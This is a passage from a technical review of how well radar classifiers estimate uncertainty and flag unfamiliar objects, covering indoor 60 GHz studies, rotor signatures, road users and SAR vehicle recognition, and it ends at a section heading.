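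Defenders of evidential networks have since given up part of the original claim. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat the evidence as imaginary observations that update a prior, and show that common evidential losses follow from a generalised form of Bayes' rule. They interpret K/S as uncertainty about the class probabilities for one input, which they call distributional uncertainty. An evidential network has only one set of weights, so it cannot represent uncertainty about them. When S is large, the mutual information between the class and its unknown probabilities is about (K − 1)/(2S), so it rises and falls with K/S. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the critics' main point, that this uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data.

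*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, which studies clicks on search results, accepts the criticism but still uses the method, following earlier advice to treat evidential uncertainty as a heuristic. It prevents the collapse to a point by rewarding spread-out distributions and stopping training early. Pandey and colleagues focus on making evidential networks learn properly, and regard high uncertainty far from the training data as an intended effect of the penalty.

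For radar engineers, the dispute matters most when they use the uncertainty score to decide whether to collect more data. A high score from an ensemble suggests that more recordings of similar objects would help, while the same score from an evidential network may only reflect the choice of λ. If the car uses the score only to decide when to check a second sensor, the score's theoretical meaning matters less than how well it separates unfamiliar objects from familiar ones.

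Shen and colleagues propose restoring the missing part by training several networks on random resamples of the training data, so that the differences between them reflect how much the answer depends on the particular examples collected. A single evidential network then learns to imitate the group. In their tests of uncertainty, this did better than existing evidential methods. The car would need only one pass, because the extra computation happens during training.

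Ensembles and dropout have no guarantee far from the training data either. In the comparison by Grefsrud and colleagues, the neural methods that fell short far from the training data were Monte Carlo dropout, an evidential network and two kinds of ensemble. The theorem on ReLU networks by Hein and colleagues suggests one reason: if all the networks become almost certain of the same class, they no longer disagree.

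## How well can short-range and Doppler radars flag unfamiliar objects?

The members of an ensemble can all predict the same wrong class, so many researchers look for unfamiliar objects more directly. They calculate a familiarity score for each echo and flag the object if the score crosses a threshold. In homes and offices, radars using such scores have separated people from fans, curtains and vacuum cleaners with an AUROC above 90%. (Most of these studies give AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50%.) On real roads, one detector flagged only 29% of the measurements of unfamiliar road users.

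### Four familiarity scores

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) explains that this score relies on networks being more confident about familiar inputs than about unfamiliar ones. This assumption can fail, since Patel's networks gave very high confidences to sandbags and concrete blocks. A faint echo from a familiar object can also receive low confidence and cause a false alarm.

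The energy score, which one of the earlier methods used to set the temperature, measures the overall level of the logits. Familiar objects should have high logits and therefore low energy, but ordinary training does not enforce this, because adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 without changing the training loss. An unusually strong echo can also raise the largest logit far above its normal range, giving an unfamiliar object the high confidence and low energy expected of a familiar one.

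The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features, the numbers in one of its inner layers. For each known class, the engineer calculates the average features μ_k of the training examples and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around that average. The score for an object with features f is its squared distance to the nearest class centre,

d² = min_k (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k).

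Dividing by the covariance puts all the features on a common scale. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 within a class and another, independent feature has one of 10. A shift of 5 in the first is five standard deviations and looks suspicious, while the same shift in the second is only half a standard deviation. The method assumes that each class forms a single rounded cloud and that unfamiliar objects lie outside it. It fails if the network's features leave out whatever distinguishes the new object. For example, training a network to tell sitting from walking doesn't require features that separate people from curtains.

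Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers train the autoencoder only on known classes and use the mean squared difference between input and output as the score. They expect larger errors for unfamiliar inputs, but *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that a flexible autoencoder can reconstruct those well too, and that the error is not a calibrated probability.

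An autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs far outside its training data. Suppose every training input is a pair of equal numbers between 1 and 2, such as (1.3, 1.3). The autoencoder can learn to store one number and output it twice, and it will then reconstruct (100, 100) perfectly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes this kind of failure and warns that it can cause autoencoders to miss obvious anomalies. Weak radar echoes can also produce misleadingly low errors. If the reconstruction error is the same fraction of every signal's amplitude, an echo with a tenth of the amplitude has a hundredth of the squared error. A faint unfamiliar object can then look more familiar than a nearby person, unless the engineer rescales the inputs.

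### Telling a seated person from a curtain

Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach at the Technical University of Munich use a small 60 GHz radar with one transmitting and three receiving antennas. The radar produces an image of distance against speed every 50 ms, and a filter removes stationary objects. In their first study, only a walking person counted as familiar. An ordinary autoencoder distinguished the person from eight moving household objects with an AUROC of 75.44%. The AUROC rose to 90.72% when they processed each image as four separate patches and used an energy calculated from the compressed patches instead of the reconstruction error.

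*MCROOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) extends the task to people sitting, standing or walking and treats every other moving object as unknown. Its autoencoder has three decoders, one for each activity, which share an encoder with three convolutional layers. Each decoder trains only on examples of its own activity. In use, all three decoders reconstruct each input, and the system flags the object if all three reconstruction errors exceed their thresholds.

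A person sitting or standing still is difficult to detect because the filter leaves little more than the movement of breathing. Adults take 12 to 20 breaths a minute, so one breath lasts three to five seconds. A preprocessing step called RESPD therefore adds up 50 consecutive images, which cover 2.5 seconds, and then moves the window forward by one image. The system can then use the rhythm of breathing to tell a person from a moving curtain.

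The team recorded four people in 16 rooms, using ten rooms for training and six for testing. The test set had 47,210 images of people and 16,050 images of nine kinds of moving object, including a table fan, a toy car, swinging plants and a robot vacuum cleaner. For comparison, the team trained three ordinary classifiers on the same activities and applied six other detection methods to each. The table shows the AUROC for *MCROOD* and for three scores from one of these classifiers, a 50-layer ResNet.

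| Score | Sitting | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 47.31% | 40.67% | 95.42% |
| Energy | 49.23% | 41.39% | 94.89% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.18% | 90.35% | 82.81% |
| *MCROOD* | 97.45% | 92.13% | 96.58% |

Confidence worked well for walking but was worse than guessing for standing, because the classifier was usually more confident about the household objects than about a person standing still. The Mahalanobis score nearly matched *MCROOD* for sitting and standing, but it took 3,121 seconds to process the whole test set, compared with 129 for *MCROOD*.

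The AUROC does not show *MCROOD*'s weakness at strict thresholds. For standing, its FPR95 is 50.94%, compared with 33.11% for the Mahalanobis score. Several of the team's later papers set thresholds to accept 95% of familiar inputs. If *MCROOD* does the same, about half of the images of household objects would pass as a standing person. An object gets through if any of the three decoders accepts it. If the published figures describe the decoders separately, 51% to 78% of these images would get through the combined system. Accepting only 80% of each activity would reduce this to 10% to 15%, but would reject more people.

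Without the breathing step, *MCROOD*'s AUROC was 12.69% for sitting and 20.73% for standing, so the household objects usually had lower errors than the people. The Mahalanobis score fell almost as far. But Kahya and colleagues describe testing "the same models" on single images, and if they did not retrain the networks, part of the drop comes from training on summed images and testing on single ones.

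### People beside fans, and unfamiliar faces

*MCROOD* assumes that the radar detects either a person or an object. If a person sits beside a running fan, the fan's stronger signal tends to make the system label the whole scene unknown. *HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) therefore counted a person with a moving object as familiar and trained on such scenes. It also lengthened the window to 200 images, or ten seconds, so that the system could detect people holding their breath. With 14 rooms for training and 14 others for testing, the AUROC was 95.71% for people standing and 93.02% for people sitting or lying.

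The comparison in *HOOD* also shows that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of score. For people standing, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 37.97% with a 34-layer ResNet, 82.29% with 50 layers and 70.69% with 101. Testing only the smallest network would have made the method look useless.

*HAROOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) identifies human activities and flags unknown objects. It classified the activity correctly 96.51% of the time and had an average AUROC of 95.04% for unknown objects. However, the team trained it on examples of a table fan and a toy car, both of which the paper lists as unknown objects. One competing method, which measures how much an input's features resemble those of random noise, scored higher than *HAROOD* for walking (98.63% against 96.13%) but only 14.45% for sitting.

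The group then turned to faces. In *FOOD*, Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues (2024) trained a system to recognise three people and reject 13 strangers, with an AUROC of 98.50%. In *FARE* (2025), they used five known people and 11 strangers, all recorded 25 cm from the radar. They trained a classifier on the known faces, fixed its weights, then attached six small autoencoders to its layers and added up their reconstruction errors. The AUROC was 89.83% using only the first layer and 96.91% using all four layers.

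*FARE* identified the known people correctly 99.30% of the time. An ordinary ResNet was almost as accurate, at 99.15%, but its confidence gave an AUROC of only 26% to 45%, depending on the known person. This means it usually assigned higher confidence to strangers than to known people. When *FARE*'s threshold was set to accept 95% of the images of known people, it also accepted about 20% of the images of strangers.

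These results may partly reflect the room or the way someone sat that day, as well as the face. At 50 ms per image, the 22,458 images of strangers amount to about 100 seconds per person, or roughly one of the study's two-minute sessions. Testing the known people on whole sessions left out of training would help rule out these effects, but Kahya and colleagues do not say whether they split the data this way.

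### Rotors that differ only in the number of blades

A radar operator may want to distinguish one aircraft from others that resemble it. In *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022) call this a near case because the unfamiliar targets are similar to the familiar ones. Separating aircraft from weather echoes would be a far case.

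The simulation covered a 5 GHz air surveillance radar and four classes of helicopter-like target, with one, two, four or six rotor blades. Blade size, rotor speed and flight speed varied within every class, so only the number of blades defined the class. Each example consisted of 64 successive spectra with 64 frequency steps each. At this wavelength and pulse rate, one step covers about 23 m/s, so the radar shows only a coarse picture of the blades' movement. Even so, a person without training can easily tell the four classes apart.

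The detectors learned from one or two familiar classes and had to flag the rest. They used two kinds of input. The spectral input was the series of spectra, with the empty frequency columns set to zero. The covariance input was a 64 × 64 matrix that records which frequencies become stronger and weaker together.

Most of the non-deep methods are standard. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training data, and an isolation forest measures how few random cuts are needed to separate an example from the rest. The local outlier factor compares the density of examples around a point with the density around its neighbours. These methods all need a shorter input, so the team used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Covariance matrices lie on a curved surface, so the team also tried tangent PCA, which first flattens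 that surface around an average matrix.

The main deep method, Deep SVDD, trains a network Φ to place familiar examples close to a fixed centre c by minimising the average of ‖Φ(x) − c‖². Each example's score is its distance from c. A variant, Deep RPO, projects the network's outputs onto 1,000 random directions and measures how far an example lies from the median in each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC over ten runs.

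| Method and input | One familiar class | Two familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine, spectra | 49.2% ± 26.7 | 45.5% ± 27.5 |
| Local outlier factor, spectra | 56.8% ± 2.4 | 61.6% ± 10.3 |
| Local outlier factor, covariance with tangent PCA | 78.4% ± 8.9 | 73.6% ± 10.1 |
| Deep SVDD, spectra | 83.0% ± 6.8 | 78.3% ± 6.7 |
| Deep RPO, spectra | 83.6% ± 5.4 | 78.1% ± 6.0 |

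The deep methods did best, but their lead over the best non-deep method was smaller than the variation between runs. Using covariance matrices as input considerably improved the local outlier factor's results, especially with tangent PCA. The team tried to build a deep network for covariance matrices, but it did not learn effectively, so the deep methods' results come only from spectra.

A few labelled examples of unfamiliar targets made a larger difference. Bauw and colleagues added examples from one of the other classes, equal to 1% of the familiar training set (about 27 signatures when one class was familiar), and trained Deep SVDD to push them away from the centre. Its AUROC rose from 83.0% to 93.9%, and to 95.1% when they also added rotated copies of the familiar signatures as artificial anomalies. When they instead mixed the 1% into the familiar data without labels, the AUROC of basic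 Deep SVDD fell to 80.8%.

Part of the improvement must come from recognising a class that also appears in the test. With one familiar class, the 27 examples come from one of the three unfamiliar classes. The researchers also used validation data containing unfamiliar targets to choose the best stage of training. An operator who has never recorded such targets could not do this, so even the results without labelled anomalies may be somewhat optimistic.

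### Why similar objects are harder to flag

When unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones, the scores of the two groups overlap. The table shows how the distance between the groups' average scores affects detection if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | AUROC | Familiar objects flagged when 95% of unknown ones are caught |
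|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1% |

On this assumption, Deep RPO's 83.6% corresponds to a distance of about 1.4. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar rotors would then raise false alarms for about 60% of the familiar ones.

How similar two objects appear to a radar depends on the measurement as well as on the objects. A sandbag and a stop sign look very different, but at long range both can return one weak peak. A swinging curtain and a seated person may be hard to tell apart in a single image, but 2.5 seconds of data separates them by capturing the person's breathing. A better measurement can therefore make an unfamiliar object easier to distinguish from familiar ones, whereas changing the score used to flag it cannot recover information missing from the echo.

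### Wheelchairs, scooters and dogs

*Radar-based Road User Classification and Novelty Detection with Recurrent Neural Network Ensembles* (Scheiner, Appenrodt and colleagues, 2019) used data from real roads, where four 77 GHz sensors on a test car recorded about 3,800 moving road users as groups of detected points. The known classes were pedestrian, pedestrian group, bike, car, truck and "garbage", which means false detections. A hidden class, left out of training, contained 22 other road users, including motorcyclists, scooters, wheelchair users, cable cars and dogs.

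The system consisted of 21 small recurrent networks, which process sequences of measurements. Fifteen networks each compared two classes, and the other six each separated one class from all the others. The probabilities from these six are independent, so all of them can be low at once, whereas a single softmax must divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes. The system flagged an object as unfamiliar when all six probabilities were below 0.55.

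The method flagged 29.01% of the samples from the hidden class and only slightly reduced performance on the known classes. The average F1 score over the six classes, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of objects found, fell from 91.46% to 90.83%. A stricter threshold would have caught more unknown objects, but the team wanted to leave the known classes almost unaffected.

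The classifier labeled most of the missed road users as pedestrians or pedestrian groups. Scheiner and colleagues find this understandable, because many were scooter riders or wheelchair users, some accompanied by people on foot. The mistake might do little harm when the car decides whether to brake, since the car would protect a wheelchair user as it would a pedestrian. It matters more for predicting movement, because a scooter is faster than someone walking. The worst outcome would be to label an unknown object "garbage" and ignore it.

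The 29% figure is imprecise. The hidden class has 790 samples, or about 36 per object, and the team set aside roughly half of them to choose the threshold. That leaves perhaps 11 objects for the test, so one unusual dog or cable car could change the result by several percentage points. The study also counts samples rather than objects. If the flagged samples were spread evenly across objects, the car would flag almost every unknown object at some point, but if they came from three or four objects, it would miss all the others.

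### From a living room to a street

The 60 GHz studies give good evidence that the detectors work in new rooms. Kahya and colleagues, who warn that radar networks can learn the room itself, used different rooms for training and testing. But in the first study, the same four people appeared in both the training and test sets, and the objects were ones the team expected to find indoors.

The number of different objects limits the evidence more than the number of images does. *MCROOD*'s 16,050 images of unknown objects cover only nine kinds. Even if a detector flagged all nine, it could still miss up to 28% of all kinds of object, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the nine are a random sample of what the detector will encounter. This assumption is doubtful for another home and clearly wrong for a street.

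Echoes also weaken with distance. The people and objects in *MCROOD* were 1 to 5 m from the radar. An object returns one ten-thousandth as much power at 50 m as at 5 m, so many unfamiliar objects on a road would produce the faint echoes on which all four scores perform poorly.

The processing also relies on a stationary radar. On a moving car, stationary objects move relative to the radar, so a filter designed to remove them would no longer isolate people. Adding up 50 images would also fail unless the car first corrected for its own movement. At 50 km/h, the car travels 0.7 m between images, which is four or five distance cells at this radar's resolution. It travels 35 m over the full 2.5 seconds and 139 m over the ten seconds used in *HOOD*, so it usually can't wait long enough to detect a person's breathing.

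*Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment* (Stelzer, Bartels et al., 2026) describes a detector designed for a moving radar. The 24 GHz radar is mounted on a train, points at the track bed and measures the train's speed. A network predicts the expected strength of each frequency at a given speed, along with its normal variation. The system compares the measured spectrum with the predictions for many possible speeds and uses the best fit as its score. Unlike plain reconstruction error, this score gives more weight to deviations at frequencies that normally vary little.

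Stelzer and colleagues trained on 20 routes and tested on ten others, with varied weather and ground. Their scores detected anomalies better than conventional measures of the spectrum under most conditions. However, they had recorded only normal operation and created the anomalies artificially, so the test does not show how the system would respond to a real fault.

There is little other radar research on this question. The radar section of the 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* names only three studies: *MCROOD*, one that uses SAR images, and one that detects anomalous targets in lists of detected points.

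Even a detector that correctly flagged unfamiliar objects on a street would not show which classifications are wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) compared detecting unfamiliar inputs with measuring a classifier's accuracy on simulated and measured SAR images, and found that the first could not substitute for the second. For example, a network may correctly classify a model of car that was not in its training data, but mistake a pedestrian similar to those in its training data for a bicycle.

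## How well can target recognition reject unknown vehicles and aircraft?

A classifier for military vehicles or aircraft also chooses from a fixed list, and the target's type may not be on it. Researchers test for this by leaving some types out of training and measuring how well a score separates them from the known types. On radar images of military vehicles, the AUROC has ranged from below 50% to above 90%, depending largely on which types the researchers left out. Detectors that use these scores also tend to reject known vehicles imaged from a new angle.

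### Measured and simulated vehicles

Most of these studies use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of measured SAR images with a resolution of about 0.3 m. The usual version contains ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

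In the standard test, a network learns from images taken at an elevation angle of 17° and classifies images taken at 15°. A harder test uses images taken at 30°. A vehicle 2.5 m high casts a radar shadow about 8 m long at 17° and 9 m at 15°, but only 4 m at 30°, so the 30° images look quite different.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment) pairs measured images of ten vehicle types from the MSTAR collection with simulated images that have the same vehicle configurations and radar settings. Real SAR images are expensive to collect, so a team may have to train a network on simulated images and hope that it works on real ones. Rainey and colleagues point out that SAMPLE's simulated images have plainer backgrounds than the measured ones.

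### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed in 2016, adds an "unknown" class to a trained network. It relies on how far an object's features lie from those of each known class.

For each class, the engineer averages the features of the correctly classified examples to find the class centre, then measures each example's distance from it. Only the largest distances show where a class ends, so the engineer fits a Weibull distribution, which suits extreme values, to the largest 20 or so. The fitted curve F_k(d) rises from 0 to 1 as the distance d becomes too large for class k.

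For a new object, OpenMax reduces the highest few logits:

z′_k = z_k · (1 − r_k · F_k(d_k)).

The factor r_k is 1 for the top class and falls in equal steps down the ranking, so it is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 if the engineer adjusts three classes. The logit of the "unknown" class is the sum of the amounts subtracted from the other logits, and softmax converts all the logits into probabilities. The system rejects the object if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

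If a network gives tank, truck and bulldozer logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax alone would give "tank" a confidence of 0.87. The table shows what OpenMax would do with the same logits if the object lay near the centre of the tank class or far from all three classes.

| | F for tank, truck, bulldozer | New logits, with "unknown" last | Tank | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tank | 0.05, 0.95, 0.99 | 3.8, 0.7, 0, 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
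| Unfamiliar vehicle | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.4, 0.7, 0, 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Unlike softmax probabilities, OpenMax probabilities can change when the same constant is added to every logit. If the unfamiliar vehicle had logits of −6, −8 and −10, the "unknown" logit would be about −14, and the system would accept the vehicle as a tank with a probability of 0.91.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The engineer collects auxiliary images that belong to none of the classes and trains the network to give them an even split. The loss is

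mean over labelled images of (−ln p_true) + λ · mean over auxiliary images of (−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k),

where K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term. With seven classes, an even split on an auxiliary image costs 1.95, while a probability of 0.94 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others costs 3.96. After training, the detector simply rejects images with low confidence. The hope is that the network will also be unsure about unfamiliar objects that were not among the auxiliary images.

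Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, made the auxiliary images harder. Their adversarial version alters each image's pixels to make the network more confident, but still trains the network to split its probability evenly among the classes. On SAMPLE, this nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in key settings. If the measure was AUROC, which cannot exceed 100%, the baseline in those settings was little better than guessing. The method did especially well when the labelled training images were all simulated.

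### Handwritten digits are easier to reject than tanks

The benefit of outlier exposure depends on how closely the unknown objects resemble the known ones. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, measured this for classifiers with very few labelled images. Inkawhich first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled SAR images, so that two altered copies of one image had similar features and different images had different ones. About 90% of these images showed ships, and none showed MSTAR vehicles.

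Inkawhich then kept that network fixed and trained a small classifier on its features, using between 1 and 25 labelled images per vehicle type. Outlier exposure reused the unlabelled images as its auxiliary set, so it needed no extra data. Each run treated seven randomly chosen MSTAR types as known and the other three as unknown. The table gives the average AUROC with 25 labelled images per type.

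| Unknown images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The other three MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on three backgrounds | 52.5% to 68.3% | 87.2% to 97.3% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

After ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about a handwritten digit than about a vehicle it knew. Outlier exposure corrected this almost completely, but it added only 2.3 percentage points for the MSTAR types. Inkawhich describes the improvement as large in all cases, but the MSTAR result does not fit that description. A likely reason is that the auxiliary images were mostly ships. Learning to be unsure about ships does little to help a network tell an unfamiliar tank from a familiar one.

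With outlier exposure, increasing the labelled images per type from 5 to 25 raised the AUROC for unknown MSTAR types, the difficult case, from 67.2% to 84.0%, but hardly changed the results for noise and digits. Even at 84%, a threshold that accepts 95% of known vehicles would reject only about 40% of unknown ones, if the scores for known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width.

Outlier exposure lowered classification accuracy only slightly. With all ten types known and 25 images of each, accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.6% after ordinary training.

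Engineers can also make artificial unknowns that are closer to the known classes. Some open-set methods blend the internal features of two known types, such as a tank and a truck, and train the network to put the blend in an extra class. This should help the network reject an unfamiliar vehicle whose features fall between those of two known types, but a new vehicle's features may not fall there. If the known classes are spread out, some blends will also look like real members of a third class, and the network will learn to reject those members too.

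### Results change with the choice of unknown types

Averages over random choices of known and unknown types can hide large differences. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) divided the ten MSTAR types into known and unknown in five ways. Each time, it trained a small convolutional network on a quarter of the training images and applied several detectors to the network's features. The table compares two of the divisions, in which the known types in one are the unknown types in the other. One group of five contains the howitzer, the infantry fighting vehicle, the scout car and the two personnel carriers. The other contains the bulldozer, the two tanks, the truck and the anti-aircraft gun.

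| Detector | AUROC, howitzer and carrier group known | AUROC, tank and truck group known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 74.2% | 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0% | 44.9% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 87.8% | 63.1% |

The Mahalanobis score, the covariance-adjusted distance described earlier, was the best of these detectors in the first division and worse than guessing in the second. Testing only the first division would therefore have favoured it. The reason for the reversal is unclear, but perhaps the known vehicles in the second division, which include a bulldozer and a truck, are so varied that the unknown armoured carriers fall between their classes. In the first division the known vehicles are more alike, and an unknown bulldozer stands out.

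Lee and Kim tried to make the detectors less sensitive to this choice by using differences between images. They rescale each image's features to mean 0 and variance 1, then subtract the features of a training image from those of the new one. The variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of features, so it is close to 0 for two images of the same type and about 2 for unrelated ones. The system compares the new image with training images of every known type and rejects it only if it fits none of them.

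Using these differences raised OpenMax's AUROC in all five divisions, to between 65% and 91%. It improved the Mahalanobis score in four divisions but made the nearest-neighbour detector worse in all five. AUROC in the hard division remained low, at 65% for OpenMax and 63% for the Mahalanobis score. The new method's AUROC values depend on a scaling constant that Lee and Kim set by hand, and they warn that another value could change the results significantly.

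### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A working system needs a threshold for rejecting unknown vehicles, but engineers usually have no examples of them to set it with. Lee and Kim therefore set the threshold for each class to the largest score among its training images. They also varied the amount of training data in the split where the howitzer and carriers were known. Their results show that such a rule can do badly even when the scores rank known and unknown vehicles well.

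| Detector and training data | AUROC | Known vehicles handled correctly | Unknown vehicles rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all images | 92.9% | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| Mahalanobis, a tenth of the images | 84.9% | 1.9% | 100% |
| OpenMax, all images | 84.7% | 62.3% | 96.0% |

With all the training data, the Mahalanobis detector generally scored unknown vehicles as farther from the training classes than known ones, but it still accepted more than nine in ten of the unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the data, the same decision rule rejected almost everything, probably because some types then had only 24 to 30 training images, too few to estimate how the features vary together. The training images would lie close to the centre of such a class, but almost any new image would be measured as far from it.

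The largest training score is also an unreliable threshold because a single odd image can set it for the whole class. Engineers could instead set the threshold so that the system accepts, say, 95% of the images of known vehicles that were held out of training. This doesn't require any unknown vehicles, and it avoids judging new images by the scores of images the network has already fitted.

### The vehicle or the ground around it

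MSTAR has another weakness as a test of rejection. Shaya's study showed that a network can often recognise the type of vehicle from the background alone, so the ground differs between types but matches between the training and test images of the same type. An unknown type also appears on different ground, so a detector could reject the image because of the unfamiliar background rather than the vehicle.

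Neither Inkawhich nor Lee and Kim tested how much of their AUROC came from the background, but there are signs that it matters. With outlier exposure and 25 labelled images per type, Inkawhich's AUROC was 97.3% for simulated vehicles on roads and 87.2% for those on grass. If the two sets contained the same vehicles, the ground accounts for the ten-point difference. Lee and Kim argue that subtracting the features of two images cancels the clutter that similar scenes have in common, which can only help if the features contain information about clutter.

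A detector that relies on the ground could perform better on MSTAR than it would in use. It might reject a known tank in a new place or accept an unknown vehicle in a familiar one. A simple check would be to blank out the vehicles and run the same detector on what remains. If the AUROC stayed well above 50%, the detector would be able to pick out unknown types from the ground alone. A better test would put known and unknown types in the same scenes. ATRNet-STAR, the civilian dataset that Shaya used, might allow this because it covers several scenes.

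### Known vehicles from a new angle

A detector that measures only how unfamiliar an image is can confuse a known vehicle seen from a new angle with a vehicle of an unknown type. It should reject the unknown type, because none of the network's classes is correct. But if the network can still recognise a T-72 seen from 30°, rejecting the image discards a correct answer.

Inkawhich trained a classifier at 17° and compared its scores for known vehicles at 15°, known vehicles at 30° and unknown vehicles. The scores separated the known vehicles at 15° from the unknown ones fairly well, but not those at 30°. A threshold strict enough to reject most unknown vehicles would also reject most known vehicles at 30°, while one lenient enough to accept those known vehicles would also accept many unknown ones. In a separate test with four types and 25 labelled images of each, the classifier was right about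 81% of the time at 30°, so many of the rejected answers would probably have been correct.

Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks on simulated SAMPLE images, adding so much random noise that the vehicles were hard to make out. The noise raised the networks' accuracy on measured validation images from 11%–26% to 73%–92%. To detect unknown targets, the team scaled each image's features to the same length and measured their distance to the nearest training example. They set the detection threshold to flag 1% of the noisy training images.

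The table shows two of the four networks that were studied closely, the least accurate on measured images (A) and the most accurate (D).

| Test images | A: flagged | A: correctly classified | D: flagged | D: correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 66% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Measured, at angles near those in training | 30% | 69% | 32% | 87% |
| Measured, at 30° | 88% | 26% | 96% | 81% |

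At 30°, the detector flagged nearly all the images for both networks, even though network D classified most of them correctly. Rejecting the flagged images would have helped with network A, since only 25 of its 100 flagged answers were correct. With network D, it would have discarded 87 correct answers and left only five of the 114 images.

The flags were of some use. On measured images near the training angles, network A correctly classified about 76% of the images that passed and 52% of those flagged. Across all 50 networks, however, the share of images that passed correlated only weakly with accuracy on that set (0.36), and at 30° the correlation was 0.02. The detector flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise, but the team did not test it on an unknown type of vehicle.

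Because the radar's elevation angle is known, an engineer could add images of known vehicles at 30° to the training set or, with fewer images, set a separate threshold for that angle. The separate threshold would work only if unknown vehicles at 30° looked even less familiar to the classifier than known ones did. Neither study tested this, since Inkawhich's unknown MSTAR vehicles were all at the familiar angle.

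### Unknown aircraft in jammed range profiles

Range profiles are even more sensitive to viewing angle. *P-SER* (Wang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) explains that the main peaks can move and change in strength as the angle changes, so one ship can produce very different profiles. A group of reflectors can also produce a few strong peaks like those of a ship. A detector based on familiar peak patterns could therefore reject a known ship and accept the reflectors.

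Wang and colleagues' system uses two receiving channels and the viewing geometry to estimate where the target's main reflecting points lie in space. The target's size and layout change less with angle than the peaks do, and the system uses this information to add new classes to a classifier without losing the old ones. A separate part, a dictionary of basic scatterers, describes the physical mechanisms behind strong local peaks and helps correct doubtful choices between ships and reflectors. Whether either part would also help reject unknown targets is an open question.

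Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, tested rejection under jamming, in which an opponent transmits signals to hide a target or create false ones. They added noise and one to four kinds of jamming to simulated profiles of twelve aircraft types. The strongest jamming had ten times the energy of the aircraft's echo. Their network separates the target's features from those of the jamming before classifying the aircraft. With all twelve types known, it was 94% accurate, compared with 86% for the best competing network.

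The rejection test used nine known aircraft types and three unknown ones. The team applied OpenMax to the network's features, using correctly classified validation profiles to find the class centres and fit the Weibull curves. OpenMax adjusted the scores of the top three classes, and the rejection threshold was 0.5. The system classified 96.29% of known aircraft correctly and accepted 99.75% of them as known, with an AUROC of 90.53%. The competing networks performed worse with the same OpenMax step.

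The published acceptance rate and AUROC do not show how many unknown aircraft the system rejected. If the scores for known and unknown aircraft follow bell curves of equal width, the very lenient threshold that accepts 99.75% of known aircraft would reject only about 17% of unknown ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of known aircraft would reject about 58%. Without the bell-curve assumption, the published figures are compatible with any rejection rate from zero to 91%.

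The test also used only one of the 220 ways to choose three unknown types from twelve. The MSTAR results suggest that another choice could give a very different AUROC. Zhao and colleagues also had measured profiles of three aircraft, but ran the rejection test only on simulated profiles. Their AUROC covers a wide range of noise and jamming levels, and performance was probably worse at the highest levels. With all twelve types known, accuracy fell to about 76% when noise and jamming were both strongest.

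## Can a limit on errors be guaranteed?

An engineer can guarantee a limit on errors, but only for inputs that come from the same source as the held-out data. The engineer can set a threshold that keeps the error rate among answered cases below 1%, for example, or have the classifier return a short list of classes that contains the true one 95% of the time. Neither method needs calibrated probabilities. The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs come from a new street or include an object of a class the classifier wasn't trained on.

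### Choosing a threshold that keeps a promise

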